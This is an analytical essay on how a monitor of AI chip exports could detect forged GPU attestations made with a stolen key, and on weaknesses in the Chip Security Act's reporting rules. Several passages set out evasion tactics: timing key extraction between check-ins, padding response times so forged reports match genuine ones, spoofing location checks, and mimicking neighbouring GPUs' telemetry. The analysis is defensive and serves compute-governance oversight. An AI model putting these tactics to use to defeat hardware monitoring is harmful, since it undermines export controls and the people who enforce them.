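| The conversation continued without any warning | WhatsApp, Facebook Secret Conversations, Viber, Wickr, Threema, Telegram X |
| The app blocked some or all messages and showed an error to the recipient | Signal, Wire, Olvid |
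| The app ended the conversation and alerted both users | Skype Private Conversations |

WhatsApp, Facebook, Signal and Skype used the same software library for the protocol but reacted differently to a clone. Cremers and colleagues suspect that most of the apps had chosen convenience over security, and developers of one popular app confirmed this for theirs. If an app lets users restart a conversation after losing all their keys, a thief with a clone can pretend to have lost them. When the genuine user returns and their messages can't be read, the app restarts the conversation again, and the thief can then pretend to have lost the keys again.

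Cremers and colleagues proposed a compromise that allows restarts but still detects many clones. Each message includes a counter and a checksum made with a key from the most recent restart. If a clone restarts the conversation, the genuine user's next message will have a checksum from the old key, and the recipient will know that a clone exists. The recipient accepts a repeated counter, because it could come from a device that failed to save its last step, but treats a lower one as proof of cloning. The counter and checksum add only 36 bytes to each message. The researchers proved with a computer-checked model that the method gives no false alarms if messages arrive in order and none go missing.

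The compromise leaves a gap that would matter for chips. If the genuine user loses all keys and has not yet restarted, a clone made earlier can continue the conversation unnoticed. Similarly, a GPU whose memory has failed would have lost the record of its own history, while a thief's copy would still have it, so the thief would look more genuine than the GPU. A monitor could close this gap by requiring an inspection before any chip restarts, but honest operators would then have to wait for an inspector after every serious fault.

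Barooti, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *On Active Attack Detection in Messaging with Immediate Decryption*, studied apps that must keep working when messages arrive out of order or not at all. They proved that in these apps, the recipient of a forgery can recognise it from the next genuine message only if each message contains information about all the earlier ones, so message size grows in proportion to the number sent.

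Including a 32-byte hash of each earlier report is practical for daily attestations, since it would add about 12 kilobytes to a report after a year. For telemetry sent every minute, it would add about 17 megabytes to each message after the same period. Barooti and colleagues also describe a method that sends less data, in which each side sends a list of the messages it has received and one hash of their contents. A genuine chip could then tell that the monitor had received a report the chip never sent. But if the operator had replaced the chip as the reporter, the list would go to the forger, who would not raise an alarm.

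### A witness the operator does not control

Public logs give people other than the signer a chance to object. In *DECIM* (Yu, Ryan and Cremers, 2017), users of a messaging service publish certificates for their temporary keys in a log whose entries nobody can delete. An impostor eventually has to add a new key, and the genuine user can find the unfamiliar entry. A public log of GPU attestations would help an honest operator in the same way. A dishonest operator would find only entries it had made itself, so someone else would need to know what the chip had done.

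An independent secret would not be enough by itself. Suppose the monitor installed a sealed module beside each GPU and required the module to countersign every report. An operator that had extracted the GPU's key could unplug the module and connect it to the server sending the forged reports. The module would countersign them without the operator having to extract its secret. To prevent this, the module would have to measure the GPU directly, for example by tracking the power it draws, and withhold its signature if the readings didn't fit the report.

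An inspector could also check for a stolen key by switching off the genuine GPU and sending a fresh challenge. If a new report still arrived in answer, someone would have to be using the GPU's key elsewhere. The operator could avoid detection by stopping the forged reports at the same time, so the test would work only if the operator did not know exactly when the inspector would switch off the GPU.

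## How long forged reports from an AI chip could go unnoticed

Nobody appears to have caught an operator forging a GPU's attestations with a stolen key, so there is no recorded case from which to take a detection time. We can still estimate one for an imaginary fleet. The figures below are an illustration and hold only under these assumptions:

- One monitor receives every report from 100,000 GPUs, each with its own attestation key.
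- Each GPU sends one signed check-in a day, at noon, in answer to a fresh nonce from the monitor.
- The monitor can afford one false alarm a year across the whole fleet, perhaps because every alarm means sending an inspector abroad.
- The thief has one GPU's key and signs the expected measurements, so every cryptographic check passes.
- The monitor links each GPU's check-ins in a hash chain, which NVIDIA's attestation does not do today.

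The fleet size is realistic. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's work on training language models with about that many GPUs. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence runs one attestation a day by default. The allowance of one false alarm a year is arbitrary, but the choice matters less than one might expect.

### Copied identity: about a day

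With linked check-ins, the monitor detects a copied identity at the first genuine check-in after a forgery. If the thief answers the monitor's challenge at noon on Monday, the conflict appears at noon on Tuesday, 24 hours later. If the monitor also accepts check-ins at other times and the thief sends one at a random hour, the conflict appears after 12 hours on average.

Any time for which the thief held the key before using it comes on top.

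Lost reports lengthen the wait. If each genuine check-in fails to arrive with probability $p$, independently of the others, the mean wait is

$$\frac{1}{1-p}\ \text{days}.$$

Data on how often GPUs are out of service give a rough value for $p$. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. Its GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time, so $p$ is about 0.005 and the mean wait grows by only about seven minutes. New hardware is less reliable. *SIGMA* (2025), an account of training on newly introduced AI accelerators, reports availability of 86.3% in the first month and 98.3% in the last, about five months later. Even at 86.3%, the mean wait is only about 28 hours.

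Some outages last much longer than these averages and can make a GPU miss several check-ins in a row. One GPU error on Delta put a server out of use for 23 hours. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of a cluster with 504 GPUs, found that training sometimes stopped for as long as 53 hours after failures at night or on a weekend. If the GPU in the example failed for 53 hours just after Monday's forgery, it would miss the check-ins on Tuesday and Wednesday, and the conflict would appear on Thursday.

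Repairs by the manufacturer can take even longer. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, with many of the failures requiring repair by the vendor. A GPU that is in a workshop for three weeks sends no genuine reports that would conflict with a thief's forged ones. But an honest operator can tell the monitor that the GPU is away, and the monitor will then know that the first report it receives is forged.

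A hash chain gives no false alarms as long as the GPU never loses its place in the chain, but that condition is hard to meet in a large fleet. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which is 80 a day or 29,200 a year. If one failure in a hundred erased a GPU's record of its latest check-in, there would be 292 false alarms a year. To stay within the monitor's allowance of one a year, at most one of those 29,200 failures could erase a record.

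### Replaced reporter: the delay formula

A hash chain can't show that another machine has started sending reports in the GPU's place, so the monitor can only look for a change in the reports. A perfect forgery would show no change, but a forger may make small mistakes. The server that holds the stolen key might answer challenges slightly faster than the GPU did, or report made-up temperatures that vary too little.

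Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the theory. Reports follow one probability distribution, $f_0$, until some unknown day, and another, $f_1$, from then on. The alarm should sound soon after the change but very rarely before it.

For each report $x$, the monitor computes how much more likely the report would be from the forger than from the genuine GPU:

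$$\ell(x) = \ln \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}.$$

The unit is the nat. A report with one nat of evidence is $e$ times, or about 2.7 times, as likely to come from the forger. Genuine reports have negative values on average and forged ones positive values. A standard method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), adds the evidence up and never lets the total fall below zero:

$$W_n = \max\bigl(0,\ W_{n-1} + \ell(x_n)\bigr).$$

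The total stays near zero while the GPU is genuine and tends to climb after the change. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

The speed of the climb is the average evidence in a forged report. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the statistical distance between the forged and genuine distributions:

$$D = \int f_1(x)\,\ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,dx.$$

Let $G$ be the mean number of reports between false alarms for a single GPU. The average delay before the alarm, counted in reports, is then roughly

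$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln G}{D}.$$

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the same rule to errors in language model output, explains why. Each observation after the change adds $D$ nats of evidence on average, and the detector needs $\ln G$ nats to raise an alarm while staying within its limit on false alarms.

The imaginary fleet sends 36.5 million reports a year. One false alarm a year is one in 36.5 million reports, so $G$ is 36.5 million and $\ln G$ is about 17.4. At that rate, the detector for any one GPU may raise a false alarm only once in 100,000 years. Each GPU sends one report a day, so the delay in reports equals the delay in days.

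| False alarms across the fleet | $G$ | $\ln G$ | Delay if $D = 1$ | Delay if $D = 0.1$ | Delay if $D = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One a year | 36.5 million | 17.4 | 17 days | 174 days | 4.8 years |
| One a week | 700,000 | 13.5 | 13 days | 135 days | 3.7 years |
| One a day | 100,000 | 11.5 | 12 days | 115 days | 3.2 years |

If $D = 0$, the delay is unbounded on every row.

Allowing one false alarm a day instead of one a year shortens the delay by only a third but causes 365 times as many wasted investigations. Dividing $D$ by ten makes the delay ten times as long.

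### How a forger can shrink D

Suppose a genuine GPU takes 200 milliseconds on average to answer a challenge, with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. The forger's server has the same spread but answers in 180 milliseconds on average. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$,

$$D = \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 20^2} = 0.5,$$

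and the delay is about 35 days. If the forger then adds a short pause, so that the averages differ by only two milliseconds, $D$ falls to 0.005 and the delay rises to nine and a half years. A pause of exactly the right length reduces $D$ to zero.

Xie and colleagues simulated a change of the same relative size, a tenth of a standard deviation. The change was too small to see by looking at the data, but CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it after 60 observations, equivalent to two months of daily reports. With a threshold of 1, it raised a false alarm long before the change. A monitor of 100,000 GPUs would need a threshold of about 17.4 to limit false alarms to one a year.

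The rule underestimates how long detection takes when reports are frequent. Fleet Intelligence allows an attestation every five minutes, or 288 a day. With the same allowance of one false alarm a year, $\ln G$ rises only to 23.1, so at $D = 0.1$ the rule predicts an alarm after 231 reports, which is 19 hours instead of 174 days. But the rule assumes that every report brings new evidence, and two temperature readings taken five minutes apart during the same job will be almost the same.

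Xie and colleagues state the result for independent reports that follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. They also require $D$ to be positive and finite, and the formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become rare. Our monitor would have rare false alarms, but it might meet none of the other conditions.

Even daily reports might not be independent. In Lablup's cluster, one training session ran for more than nine days, so a week of check-ins could all describe the same job. The monitor would also need an accurate description of forged reports before receiving any. The formula is a lower limit on the average delay for any detector with the same false-alarm rate, so a monitor that relies on a guess will usually take longer.

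$D$ is infinite when a forged report contains something a genuine GPU could never send, such as the nonsensical measurements in one of the TEE.fail quotes. A monitor that checked those measurements would need only one report to detect the forgery.

### What is known about D

No published study appears to have measured $D$ between forged and genuine reports from AI chips. A measurement would also be hard to generalise, because $D$ depends at least as much on the forger as on the chip. A forger with the key can reproduce the signed part of a report exactly, so that part adds nothing to $D$. Any difference must come from the timing, the network route or the telemetry, all of which the operator controls.

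The closest measurements are of GPUs that were about to fail. In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared telemetry from the eight hours before a fault with healthy telemetry in a cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs at ByteDance. The divergence had a mean of 1.785 and a median of 0.813 for GPU temperature, and a mean of 1.705 and a median of 0.880 for memory temperature. It was never below 0.1 for either temperature.

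With these values, the formula would give a delay of 10 to 21 days. I would not rely on that range, because Sun and colleagues compared windows of one-minute readings rather than single daily reports. Also, an overheating GPU's temperature readings are not disguised, whereas a forger can use years of records to replay a healthy GPU's usual readings.

They built a warning system called Falcon to turn the telemetry into alarms, and ByteDance ran it for a month on more than 10,000 GPUs. They tuned it to raise few false alarms so that it wouldn't waste engineers' time. It raised 50 alarms, and engineers confirmed 40 of them. Ten false alarms a month on 10,000 GPUs would be about 1,200 a year on 100,000, compared with the single false alarm in the example.

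Falcon also missed many faults. In tests on past data, it caught 80% of overheating cases but only 42% of cases of one type of memory failure. Without the requirement that a warning sign persist, it caught 69% of those memory failures, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 61% to 29%. Faults were hard to detect partly because healthy GPUs changed their behaviour whenever they changed jobs, and some optional readings disappeared from the telemetry for days.

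One of Falcon's methods might help against forgery. It compares each GPU with up to seven others in the same server running the same task. If an operator removed one GPU and invented its readings, the invented readings would have to rise and fall with those of the other GPUs. However, the operator's software can read the other GPUs' temperatures as they change, and could send a slightly altered copy in place of the missing GPU's readings.

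Large-scale forgery is easier to notice than a single case. Suppose the fleet belongs to 100 operators with 1,000 GPUs each, and one operator replaces all 1,000 reporters on the same day. At $D = 0.01$, the monitor would need 4.8 years to detect the forgery from a single GPU's reports. If it adds up the evidence from all the operator's GPUs, it collects 10 nats a day. It also monitors 100 operators instead of 100,000 GPUs, so $G$ falls to 36,500 and $\ln G$ to 10.5, and the alarm comes after about one day.

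This calculation assumes that the small differences in the 1,000 forged reports are independent of one another. An honest operator who installs a new driver on 1,000 servers also changes all their reports at once, so the monitor would have to distinguish a driver update from forgery. The dishonest operator could also replace one GPU at a time rather than all at once. Combining the reports doesn't help if none of them contains any evidence of forgery.

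### Missed check-ins and innocent gaps

A monitor might notice the theft itself, because the operator has to take the chip out of service to extract its key. If the chip checks in once a day, though, the operator has almost 24 hours to extract the key without missing a check-in. The fastest published extractions, from Intel servers, took between about 15 and 45 minutes. Extracting a GPU's key may take much longer, and nobody appears to have demonstrated it publicly. The minute-by-minute telemetry would stop during the extraction unless the operator's server sent fake data.

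More frequent check-ins would expose the gap, along with many gaps that have innocent causes. The table is based on the assumption that 0.5% of the fleet, or 500 GPUs, is out of service at any moment, as on Delta.

| Time between check-ins | Check-ins missed during a 45-minute extraction | Innocent missed check-ins a day |
|---|---|---|
| One day | None, if the operator times it well | 500 |
| One hour | None, if the operator times it well | 12,000 |
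| Five minutes | About 9 | 144,000 |

The 144,000 missed check-ins would come in runs, since a GPU that is out of service misses several in a row, but these runs would be about as long as an extraction. Cui and colleagues estimate that a GPU server on Delta ran for 67 hours between failures and took 18 minutes to return. With about four GPUs per server, as on Delta, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would have 25,000 servers and about 9,000 short interruptions a day. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers assumed that every GPU error interrupts the server.

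Counts of serious failures are much lower:

- The rate that Salpekar and colleagues give for 100,000 GPUs comes to 80 failures a day.
- Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 504 GPUs, which scales up to about 61 a day.
- In a recurring job on 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues also counted 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs per server, this would be about 29 a day for the example fleet.

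If operators stole ten keys a year and each theft caused one gap, then at 80 failures a day the monitor would see 2,920 gaps from failures for every gap from a theft.

An operator's explanation for a gap in the reports would seldom show whether the gap was innocent. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, faulty memory caused 23% of interruptions, while planned maintenance and reboots together caused about 12%. A dishonest operator could plausibly blame any of these. A sudden loss of readings is not suspicious in itself either. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) examines cases at a German computing centre in which a GPU lost its connection to its own server. The readings looked normal until the failure, and then some or all of them vanished. To a remote monitor, this would look the same as an operator unplugging the GPU.

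Careful operators also keep repaired machines offline for longer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fleet of thousands of GPUs in which every repaired server must pass a test of two to two and a half hours before it returns to work. In Lablup's cluster, the median interruption to training was 1.9 hours when software restarted the job and 3.3 hours when people did. One interruption lasted more than nine hours because nobody had renewed the GPUs' software licences after a hardware replacement. If the monitor investigated only gaps of more than a day, it would spare most honest operators, but it would also miss any extraction as quick as those on Intel's servers.

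The monitor could check which servers have the gaps. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a large training job, often because its operators already distrusted it. But another gap would be less surprising in a server with a history of faults, and an operator who knew this would choose such a server for the theft.

Random inspections avoid the need to judge each gap. If the monitor inspected 1% of them, it would make about 292 visits a year at 80 failures a day. A single theft would have a 99% chance of escaping. But an operator who stole 100 keys, with a separate gap for each, would face at least one inspection with a probability of

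$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

The inspection would still have to find something, such as an opened GPU or an empty slot.

### The reporting rule in the Chip Security Act

Even after someone notices a failed check, the authorities may not find out for some time if that person has no duty to tell them. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they have been smuggled. Its reporting provisions have become weaker since the first version.

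Under the House bill of May 2025, archived by AGORA as *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), the Secretary of Commerce must, within 180 days of the Act becoming law, require export licence holders to "promptly report" credible information that a chip is in the wrong place, has gone to the wrong user or has been tampered with. Tampering includes attempts to "spoof" the security mechanism, which would cover forged reports.

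Representative Huizenga of Michigan wrote the version of 28 June 2026 and proposed adding it to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). The Secretary would have one year to issue a final rule, which "may include" a duty to report. The duty would have to allow a "reasonable time" for people to verify or repair the mechanism, and the amendment leaves the length of that time to the final rule.

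| | House bill, May 2025 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is a reporting duty compulsory? | Yes, the Secretary "shall require" it | No, the final rule "may include" it |
| Deadline for the rule after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| What triggers a report | Credible information about diversion or tampering | A failure to confirm that the chip has not been diverted, including cases with evidence of tampering |
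| How soon someone must report | Promptly | After a reasonable time to verify or repair |
| Who must report | Holders of export licences | Left to the regulations |

The later text is stricter in one respect, because a failed check alone could require a report, even if nobody had credible information that anything was wrong. Allowing some time for repairs is also sensible. With thousands of innocent gaps a month, the Commerce Department would otherwise receive reports about every crashed server.

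But an operator could also use the time allowed for repairs to steal a key. If the rule gave operators ten days, an operator could disconnect a GPU on 1 March, extract its key, and have a server sending forged reports with valid signatures by 8 March. The mechanism would seem to work again before anyone had to report the failure. An allowance of a few hours would be harder to exploit, but too short for many real repairs.

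The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). In July, *Tech* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks's website, reported that senators planned to include the Act in their own defence bill. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Negotiations over the Act continued in November.

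On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of bills on chip sales to China that committee members wanted in the year-end defence package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed the news from Politico. If Congress passed Huizenga's text at the end of December 2026, the final rule would be due by the end of 2027, and it might not include a reporting duty.

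A reporting duty would do little against forged reports, because they pass the check and leave no failure to report. The amendment also lists location checks, which measure how quickly a chip answers a trusted server nearby. An attacker could pass these too by leaving a server with the stolen key at the approved site, because that server would be answering from the right place.

The amendment's other options include "periodic on-site audits", which could reveal that a GPU is missing from its slot. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department need not choose audits and that "periodic" does not mean random. This is a good objection, because an operator who knew the date of the next audit could bring the GPU back for the day.
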